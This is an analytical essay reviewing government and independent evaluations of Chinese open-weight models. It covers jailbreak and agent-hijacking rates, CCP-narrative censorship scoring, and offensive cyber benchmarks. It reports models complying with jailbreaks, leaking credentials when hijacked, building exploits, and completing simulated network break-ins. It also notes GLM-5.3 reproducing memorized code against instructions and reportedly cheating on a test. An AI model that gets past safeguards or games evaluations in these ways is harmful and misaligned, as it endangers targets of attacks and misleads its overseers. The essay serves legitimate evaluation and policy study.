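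OpenAI and Anthropic can block a newly discovered jailbreak on their own services, but Z.ai can't do so for copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. A delay before release, like the one for GLM-5.3, gives a developer time to strengthen a model's controls, but it can't prevent someone from removing the refusals afterward. These limits also apply to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

The lower bound applies to misuse, not to hijacking. A company that runs an email agent wants the agent to resist attacks, so it has no reason to weaken the model and can add its own protections. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling its actions. A company can also use a modified model. According to Ticong, Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. A careful company could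 therefore have fewer hijackings than CAISI's figures suggest, although an attacker who tailors attacks to its system could cause more.

### The model and the developer's service

The 94% figure for R1-0528 applies to the downloaded model. DeepSeek's own service might have blocked some of the requests with filters that CAISI's copy lacked.

DeepSeek's official API offered little additional protection, at least for V4 Pro. Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through it, and their jailbreaks nearly always worked. We can't tell from their results whether Z.ai's service would block the biology questions that GLM-5.2 answered on CAISI's servers.

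### Hartford's critique

Hartford calls the DeepSeek report a "hit piece" that uses security as a pretext for protecting American companies. Hartford's main factual point is that the report contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data, and NIST's list of findings includes none. Readers who concluded from it that DeepSeek's weights spy on people were mistaken. But CAISI didn't list a search for backdoors among its main findings, so the lack of such evidence doesn't show that the weights are free of backdoors.

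Hartford suggests that readers run DeepSeek's weights on their own computer and monitor the network to see that the model sends nothing. This test is a good answer to the fear that a downloaded model secretly sends data to China, but it wouldn't detect a backdoor that changes the model's answers, such as one that makes it write insecure code. It also doesn't cover agents, which can send data because their users give them email accounts and command lines. The agents in CAISI's simulation gave away login credentials while their models ran on downloaded weights.

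Hartford also complains that NIST deliberately confused three situations: using DeepSeek's own app or API, running the weights locally, and using a copy hosted by a trusted third party. Data goes to China only in the first case, so Hartford is right that warnings about data don't apply to people who run the model themselves, and NIST's summary would be clearer if it said so. But NIST's hijacking and jailbreak findings don't depend on where data goes. They come from the downloaded weights, so they apply most directly to people who run DeepSeek's models locally, whom Hartford considers safe.

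Hartford also suggests that testing more open models would have shown that open models in general have weaker safeguards. NIST ran the capability tests on gpt-oss, the one American open-weight model in the evaluation, but it is less clear whether the security tests included it, because NIST doesn't list the models in each test. The hijacking ratio refers to "U.S. frontier models", which may exclude gpt-oss, and the jailbreak rate refers to "U.S. reference models", which may include it.

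Whether gpt-oss was among the reference models matters for Hartford's argument, because the essay describes the larger gpt-oss model as "hilariously easy to jailbreak". If it was included, then by the range Ticong reported it complied with no more than about 12% of requests, which would show that an open-weight model could resist the technique that worked on DeepSeek. If it wasn't, CAISI compared an open model only with closed ones, and Hartford's explanation remains possible. Publishing each model's security results alongside the summary would settle the question.

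The hacking contest results partly support Hartford's view. The contest included an American open-weight model, Meta's SecAlign-70B, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the open-weight models as generally less robust than the others. But GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks, so publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily leave it with weak resistance.

Hartford attributes DeepSeek's jailbreak results to lower spending on safety training, and criticizes CAISI for not testing early American models such as GPT-3 for comparison. A company choosing a model in 2025 had little reason to care how GPT-3 performed in 2020, or why DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. The cause matters more for predicting what Chinese developers will do next. If it was low spending, they can fix much of the problem when they choose to, and GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious hacking requests suggest that Z.ai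 had begun fixing it.

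## Censorship and state narratives

A chatbot can mislead people about Chinese politics by leaving out important facts, repeating false official claims, or giving one-sided advice, even if it answers every question. NIST calls the result of CAISI's test a measure of censorship, but the test mainly captures whether a model repeats official claims, so a model could withhold a lot of information and still get a low score.

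### Refusals, omissions, false claims and slant

Refusals are the easiest form of censorship to count, and users notice when a model withholds information this way. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models, put together 1,360 prompts on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution. DeepSeek R1 refused or censored about 85% of them, according to nankezhou's *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*.

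Euronews (2026) describes an academic study in which Chinese models gave shorter and less accurate answers to sensitive questions, because they left out key information or disputed the question's premise. The researchers worried that users might not realize the answers were censored.

One can check a false official claim against evidence. According to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Alibaba's Qwen described reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, as "baseless speculation".

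Slant often can't be detected by checking facts, because advice isn't true or false. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend escalation in foreign-policy scenarios, especially those involving the United States, Britain or France.

China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) argues that the Communist Party seeks to promote its own account of events as well as remove others, an aim the Party calls "guiding public opinion". A programmer who gets an answer about the Tiananmen massacre from an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek may therefore wrongly conclude that nothing else is left to remove.

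### How the narrative test works

For its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. It checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. In December it used a larger set of questions and talking points, and added Spanish and Arabic. NIST defines the CCP alignment score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. NIST's web summaries include no sample questions, and the details of the grading are in the full DeepSeek report.

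For example, the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek about Xinjiang's "reeducation camps". In Chinese, the chatbot described them as vocational training centers set up to maintain stability, and claimed that they had widespread support from all ethnic groups. Suppose a grader checks this answer against four talking points: that the camps were training centers, that they kept the region stable, that all ethnic groups supported them, and that foreign critics invented the abuses. The answer agrees with the first three, so it would score 75%.

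Under NIST's definition, a refusal agrees with no talking points, so it would score zero unless CAISI adjusted for refusals. A model that refused all 190 questions would then look completely uncensored, as would one that made up answers unrelated to the party line. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) gives an example of a made-up answer from the study that Euronews described. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model called him "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology".

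The average also does not show how the talking points are distributed across answers. A model can score 25% by including one of four talking points in every answer, or by including all four in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest. A reader might notice the second pattern much sooner.

Grading also takes judgment. "Beijing describes the camps as training centers" accurately reports a government's position, while "the camps are training centers" endorses it. Some talking points are also true. NIST's September finding concerns "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, but its December definition refers only to talking points, so it could include true statements that the party likes to emphasize.

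### Results for DeepSeek and Kimi

NIST reported in September that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The first two rows below show some of the underlying rates for DeepSeek V3.1, as given by Ticong. The December figures come from NIST.

| Evaluation | Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% |
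| September 2025 | US reference models | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% | About 26% |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Not stated | About 26% |

Ticong gives only one range for the American models, and the table assumes that it covers both languages.

V3.1's rate was at least four times the American rate in Chinese, but only about twice as high in English. If each of the 190 questions counted as a single yes-or-no result, V3.1's English score would amount to about ten questions and the American score to between four and six, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. V3.1's Chinese score would amount to about 23 questions, too many to be due to chance. NIST's fourfold ratio covers all three DeepSeek models, and R1-0528 was the most censored of them, so its English results may have been clearer. But the ratio may not apply to an American company whose customers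 write in English.

NIST warns that scores in the two reports can't be compared because the question set changed, so Kimi K2 Thinking's 26% in Chinese doesn't mean it is twice as censored as V3.1. Kimi can be compared with R1-0528, because CAISI ran both models on the new set. Kimi scored much lower in English than in Chinese, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

In December 2025, NIST still described R1-0528, released that May, as the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. Neither V3.1, released in August, nor Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, surpassed it. CAISI's results up to the end of 2025 therefore don't support the claim in *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, that "ideological alignment with the CCP is deepening with every new model".

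### The model and the website's filter

DeepSeek's website censors answers after the model has written them. When DW asked about the camps in English, the chatbot produced 677 words that mentioned mass detention and torture, and deleted them two seconds later. The copies CAISI downloaded had no such filter, so the party narratives in its results must come from the models' training, as Ticong also points out.

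*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin for more than 100 prompts to the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots, whereas CAISI found large differences between languages. The filter may explain the disagreement. If it blocked a subject in every language, a chatbot would look equally censored in all of them, even if the model behind it would have answered frankly in English.

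Many early users concluded from local tests that only DeepSeek's website was censored. In January 2025, for example, Fortune (2025) ran a small version of R1 on a laptop and got answers about Tiananmen and the repression of the Uyghurs. But that version was a distillation, not the full R1 that CAISI tested. DeepSeek had made it by training another company's open model (Qwen or Llama) to imitate R1.

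More recent research also suggests that a distilled model may not inherit the original's censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it described "internment-type facilities". This is probably because a distilled model learns only from the answers its developer collects, which may have nothing to do with Chinese politics. Developers who start from the Chinese weights have a harder task. In *Guided Intelligence*, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reports finding in its own tests that they struggled to remove the party's guidance. CAISI's score for a Chinese model may therefore not apply to versions built on it, so companies need to test their own.

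The behavior comes from training, but the developer may not have intended it. A model might repeat official claims because the Chinese-language internet contains so many of them. American models seem to pick up some of these claims too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The influence of Chinese-language text probably explains part of the difference between V3.1's two scores. It can't easily explain the difference between V3.1 and the American models in Chinese, unless DeepSeek trained on much more heavily censored text.

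Some models also learned facts in training that their answers usually omit or contradict. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward, chosen because Alibaba's Qwen3-32B sometimes answers them falsely and sometimes correctly. Qwen couldn't answer correctly even some of the time if it had never seen the facts in training, so suppression explains its false answers better than ignorance does, at least for these questions. Before CAISI's test, the House Select Committee on the CCP had gone further, claiming in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek covertly manipulates its answers as Chinese law requires. CAISI's scores fit that claim, but they can't establish why DeepSeek trained its models as it did.

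### What independent tests add

Academic researchers have also found that Chinese models handle sensitive subjects worse than foreign ones, though results vary by model. In the study that Euronews described, DeepSeek gave inaccurate answers 22% of the time, while no model from outside China exceeded 10%. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were inaccurate only 8% of the time. The researchers counted both refusals and inaccurate answers as possible censorship, so their method covers behavior that CAISI's score may miss.

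CAISI's questions are all about China, so they may miss Chinese state messaging in answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes an experiment with questions about human rights, opposition movements and minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in question. The effect was weakest in English.

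When the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China, about 80% of the answer consisted of China's official positions, with few specifics about the attack. The service chose this single answer to illustrate a warning. A more systematic but still small audit by Policy Genome put seven questions about the war to six models. CEPA reports that DeepSeek's answers were mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims or added misleading details. CAISI did not test Russian, so its low scores for Kimi in Spanish and Arabic don't establish that Chinese models are reliable in every language other than Chinese. UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* lists traces of Chinese government controls in eight languages, including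 Japanese, Thai and Hindi.

The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) reports that DeepSeek answered some sensitive questions relatively impartially and predicted that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably fail. It concludes that DeepSeek isn't simply a propaganda machine. CAISI's results support this conclusion, because V3.1 went along with only 12% of the party narratives even in Chinese.

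### From censorship to national security

According to NIST, censorship in DeepSeek's models may also pose a risk to national security. For political narratives to harm national security, a model must repeat misleading claims in the language people use with it and the kind of task they give it. Readers must then believe those claims, and their false beliefs must affect something that matters to the country's security, such as public support for an ally or an official's decision. CAISI tested only whether models repeat the claims in answers to direct questions.

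The argument fails for a coding tool. A programmer who asks for a faster database query gives the model no reason to discuss Taiwan, and a Communist Party talking point in the code would be easy to spot and harmless.

Political training might affect code in another way, however. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. A programmer building a website for a Tibetan charity could then get less secure code than one building the same site for a bakery. This security problem could cause harm even if nobody believed any propaganda. FDD concludes that Chinese models "act on" the party line, which suggests a purpose, but the flaws could also be an accidental side effect of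 training a model to avoid certain subjects. Few coding requests mention such subjects, and CAISI's narrative score does not measure code quality.

The argument is stronger for a tutor or a news summarizer, because users rely on them for facts. Its strength also depends on the subject and the language. A mathematics tutor would almost never face a question like CAISI's, but a history tutor that teaches in Chinese might face many, and students often lack the knowledge to notice what an answer leaves out. A news summarizer works from an article, which might keep the model closer to the facts, but the model might also omit the sensitive parts. CAISI's questions don't test this, so a publisher would have to compare the summaries with the original articles.

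A biased AI tutor would mostly harm its students' education. It becomes a national-security matter if a great many people rely on it, and the adoption figures don't show how many Americans get their news or history from Chinese models. Bias could affect security more directly by misleading a few important readers. If a defense ministry analyst used Kimi to summarize Chinese-language reporting on Taiwan, one omission could affect a decision, even if few other people used the model. Such an office has good reason to avoid Chinese models for this work, but much less reason to forbid them for tasks like sorting invoices.

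Hartford replies that echoing Chinese views is "not a security vulnerability". This is correct in the technical sense, because an echoed talking point doesn't give an attacker access to anything. But the AI Action Plan also told CAISI to assess "malign foreign influence", which is a different kind of risk from a software flaw. NIST could have avoided some of the confusion by presenting the two separately, instead of warning of security shortcomings and censorship in the same sentence of its summary.

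### American models and American bias

Hartford also complains that NIST "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias", which is true of the published findings. CAISI gave the American and Chinese models the same questions but looked only for Chinese Communist Party narratives. The American models' score of 2–3% therefore shows that they rarely repeat those narratives, but not whether they are neutral about the US government's claims.

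Academic comparisons can have the same limitation. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, each asked in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. It scores the 7,200 answers for Chinese state propaganda and for hostility to the United States, so a model that uncritically repeated official US claims would do well on both measures.

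A comparable test of American bias would need a list of misleading claims by US governments, and CAISI would have to ask models from both countries about them. American models would probably do well on famous claims, such as the 2003 claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because American newspapers have discredited them at length. They might do worse on claims that the American press largely accepts. Writing the list would also be awkward for CAISI, an office of the Commerce Department, so a university would be a better author.

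CSIS gives every model the same foreign-policy scenarios and compares the recommendations, so nobody has to decide in advance which government's claims count as propaganda, although someone still has to decide what counts as escalation. Before testing DeepSeek-V3, CSIS had tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2, and found notable differences among them.

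The comparison also depends on which American models CAISI tested. Hansen (2025), in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, notes that CAISI left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that has a record of producing misinformation and hateful language. That record doesn't show that Grok would repeat Chinese party narratives, but CAISI's results for American models cover only those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

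DeepSeek's models still repeated more of Beijing's misleading claims than the American models did, and a school that wants to avoid Chinese propaganda can rely on that result. But a school that wants a tutor free of any government's influence would also need to know how often the models repeat other governments' misleading claims, which the evaluation didn't test.

### No scores after December 2025

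NIST's page on DeepSeek V4 Pro and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 both leave out censorship without giving a reason. NIST still lists "malign foreign influence" among the subjects CAISI must assess.

Technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the missing scores for V4 and GLM-5.2, because CAISI was running both models on its own servers and already had the questions. A score for GLM-5.2 would have been especially useful because its developer, Z.ai, also made ChatGLM, one of the two Chinese models that were about as accurate as foreign ones in the academic study. The score could have shown whether that was still true of Z.ai's newer and much more capable model.

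## Offensive cyber capability

CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 leave out censorship, but all three cover hacking skill, with harder tests than in 2025. CAISI also began having models write working exploits, and UK AISI's simulated company network was used to test how far a model could get through a complete break-in.

CAISI often expresses the results as a lag behind American models, but an attacker only needs a model that can break into the chosen target. If American models could first break into a badly maintained office network in February, a Chinese model six months behind could do it in August. An office that hadn't repaired its network by then would be vulnerable, even if newer American models could break into better-defended networks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore treats the lag as preparation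 time for defenders who can already use the best closed models.

Saxe goes further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that the trailing open model is the greater danger. In Saxe's view, most criminal hacking groups aren't held back by any single task, and a model they run privately could help with many tasks at once while one person supervises a team of agents. How convincing this is depends on what criminals lack. If they lack rare skills, such as turning a browser flaw into a working exploit, only the best models would help them much. If they mostly lack competent labor, a cheap model some months behind would help a great deal. The two main tests of 2026 roughly match these two possibilities.

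### Exploits for Chrome

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures the rarer skill of turning a known flaw into an exploit. It uses 41 flaws from after 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the program code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. An attacker is in much the same position when a patch is public but many users haven't installed it yet.

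The benchmark has 16 flags, which mark how far an exploit gets. A model earns the early flags by reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. It earns later ones by reading and changing the program's memory, and then by taking control of what the program does. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

CAISI reports the share of available flags that a model captures, so a score of 32% doesn't mean a third of the exploits worked. If every task offers all 16 flags, a model that captures the first five each time scores 31% without completing an exploit.

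This benchmark is less likely to record false successes, like the crashed servers that counted as solved on CVE-Bench in 2025. According to Anthropic, which has used the benchmark on its own models, the scoring program checks the lower levels by comparing how the flawed and repaired versions of V8 behave. For the higher levels, it repeats the exploit with memory arranged differently, so an exploit that relies on a fixed memory location fails.

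### A break-in with 32 steps

The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, and the score is the number of steps completed.

The steps build on one another, so failing one can end the attempt. UK AISI warns that this makes a poor result hard to interpret. An agent may stop at step 11 because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step, or because it has lost track of a long plan.

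The simulation is also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and an agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its builders included a path to the goal, which a real network may not have. An agent that reaches step 17 in the simulation might therefore lose its access at step 4 in a company with a good security team, though criminals can look for companies without one.

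### GLM-5.2

In its July 2026 report, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. GLM-5.2 scored well behind the best American models on both of the report's hacking benchmarks, ExploitBench and the CTF-Archive-Diamond practice challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
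| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest on the practice challenges but trailed Mythos Preview by 16.5 points at writing exploits. A single cyber score would not show this difference.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI took from ExploitBench. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, a model completed before it refused or was blocked. An exploit task looks the same whether it comes from a security researcher or a criminal, so safeguards that react to the stated purpose stop only attackers who reveal their intent.

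UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as analyzing an unfamiliar program or attacking a website. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, ranging from those for a data analyst with little security knowledge to those for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels.

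GLM-5.2 did worse in long attacks than on short tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with the older Opus 4.5. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, also found this weakness. Compared with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the model showed similar technical depth on limited tasks but did worse on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, none of which it solved. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro similarly matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker and slightly older Anthropic model, on The Last Ones.

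### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2, and CAISI and UK AISI reported on it a week later. NIST published their results for both main tests.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
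| Attempts that finished The Last Ones | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2's score is three points higher than in CAISI's own report, where the margin of error was 0.9 points, so small differences on this benchmark deserve little weight.

Kimi was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but further behind the leading American models. GLM-5.2 trailed the best American score in its report, Mythos Preview's 57.2%, by 36 points. Kimi trailed the average of the leading American models by 44 points. The gap grew because that average was 19 points above Mythos Preview's score. Someone who read only the comparison with American models could miss that the best open-weight model had become more dangerous within weeks.

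One of Kimi's ten attempts at the simulation The Last Ones succeeded, which is the more worrying result. The other nine reached step 15 on average. NIST concluded that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A few months earlier, this capability had been rare even among American models. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model ever to finish the simulation, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

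Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the exploits or the network attack. CAISI's estimate of Kimi's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

### What 41 flaws and ten attempts allow

Kimi completed no exploits on ExploitBench, but that doesn't prove it can't write one. If a model has a chance p of completing an exploit for a randomly chosen flaw, its chance of failing on all 41 is

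(1 − p)^41

If the true rate of complete exploits were 7%, the chance of seeing none in 41 would be about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard, 0 of 41 is compatible with any true rate up to about 7%. At a rate of 7%, an attacker with many similar flaws would get a complete exploit from about one in 14.

By the same formula, if Kimi shared the American models' success rate of 20 in 41, its chance of failing on all 41 flaws would be about one in a trillion, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. But the flaws all come from one program, which Google defends unusually well, so Kimi might do better against the neglected software that many companies run.

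Ten attempts on The Last Ones give an even less precise estimate. Kimi's one success is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. A model with a 45% rate would have about a 2% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, and a model with a 0.25% rate would have about the same chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison between Kimi and the model that succeeded seven times is more reliable. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split of the eight successes at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

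The width of that range matters less to an attacker because attempts are cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2. If Kimi cost the same, each success would cost on average about $100 at the top of the range, $460 at a success rate of one in ten, and $18,000 at the bottom. A criminal gang that extorts companies could afford any of these amounts. The greater obstacle is that a real network doesn't reset after a failed attempt, and the failure may alert the company.

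Models below the frontier cost much less to run. UK AISI put the cost of the same run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the short tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could try a task more than 40 times with V4 Pro for the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.5.

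### American models without their filters

CAISI and UK AISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, as CAISI had done in the capability tests for its GLM-5.2 report. A model scores zero on any task that a filter blocks, so leaving the safeguards on would have understated the models' skill.

Because the institutes ran the American models with their filters off, the test is a good comparison of American and Chinese technology but a poor guide to what criminals can use. Members of the public who try to write a Chrome exploit with an American model face the filters, while anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the full ability behind its 32% result. To compare the models as tools for criminals, the institutes would also have to run the American ones with the filters on and let the testers try to get around them.

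### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai published its own comparison with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model open only to vetted organizations, and Baptista and Chen give the results.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
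| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. It also gained less from four extra hours, completing 25 more tasks (a 24% increase), while Mythos 5 completed 66 more (a 36% increase). That fits the weakness in long attacks that UK AISI and Irregular had found in GLM-5.2.

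Z.ai's 54.4% on ExploitBench isn't directly comparable with CAISI's scores. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and pooled the flags from three rounds of each task, which tends to raise the score. But the improvement over GLM-5.2 is too large to come from the scoring alone. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

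CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on September 17 (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published their own study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

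Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and it had restricted access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. Both practices look responsible if open release is reckless. Anthropic also chose the attacks, and it knows better than anyone which ones Claude can block, so Claude's perfect result is the least informative part of the study.

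The findings about GLM-5.3 itself have better support. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, the model refused none of 13 attack scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, so Z.ai's account and Anthropic's low opinion of the released model can both be right.

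### Long attacks and memorized code

Irregular's scenarios draw on real incidents. The model has to choose a way in, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, had completed none. In the successful runs, GLM-5.3 moved from one compromised program to internal services, coordinated work on several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they broke.

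Succeeding "at least once" is a lenient standard, because a model is more likely to meet it the more attempts it gets. Irregular's result shows that GLM-5.3 can sometimes carry out a long attack, but not how often it would succeed.

In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. A review found that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of its successful runs. A model that has memorized the original program can spot a planted flaw because the code differs from the original, without understanding why the flaw is dangerous. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular forbade it.

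Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so GLM-5.3's use of it doesn't show that its abilities are less genuine than theirs. It does weaken tests that use public software, such as ExploitBench, whose flaws and patches have been public for some time. An attacker who targets the same well-known software still benefits from whatever the model remembers about it, but a score that relied on memory would overstate the threat to a company's private code.

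### The lag in cyber

CAISI, UK AISI, Epoch AI and Irregular have all compared recent Chinese models with older American ones. In UK AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months.

| Tester | Model | American level it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
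| UK AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2, the first to show similar progress | About 8 |

The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last row shows the number of months between the releases of GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.3. UK AISI trusts its 4-month result, from short tasks, more than its 7-month result, from simulated networks, because it has many more short tasks. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

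GLM-5.3 has longer lags in the table than GLM-5.2, although it is much better at hacking. The tests differ, but the timing of American progress may also explain part of this. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had observed. A Chinese model that has not reached their level is matched to an American model from February or earlier. If the match is from February, a Chinese model released in June is four months behind and one released in August is six months behind, even if the August model has closed most of the gap to the April models.

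UK AISI warned in its study that it couldn't predict from GLM-5.2's short lag whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived, citing GLM-5.3 as an example. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is less capable, at the level of early 2026. If Fasano and colleagues are right, organizations that had counted on open-weight models staying below the April level had only about five months to prepare.

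### The same models in defense

Defenders also use these models. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview during its restricted release.

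Finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a patch and they install it. Publishing a patch also gives attackers the flawed program and the repair, which is what a model receives in ExploitBench. As models get better at turning patches into exploits, users have less time to update. A large company with a security team may become safer as models improve, but a small firm that updates its computers twice a year will probably become less safe.

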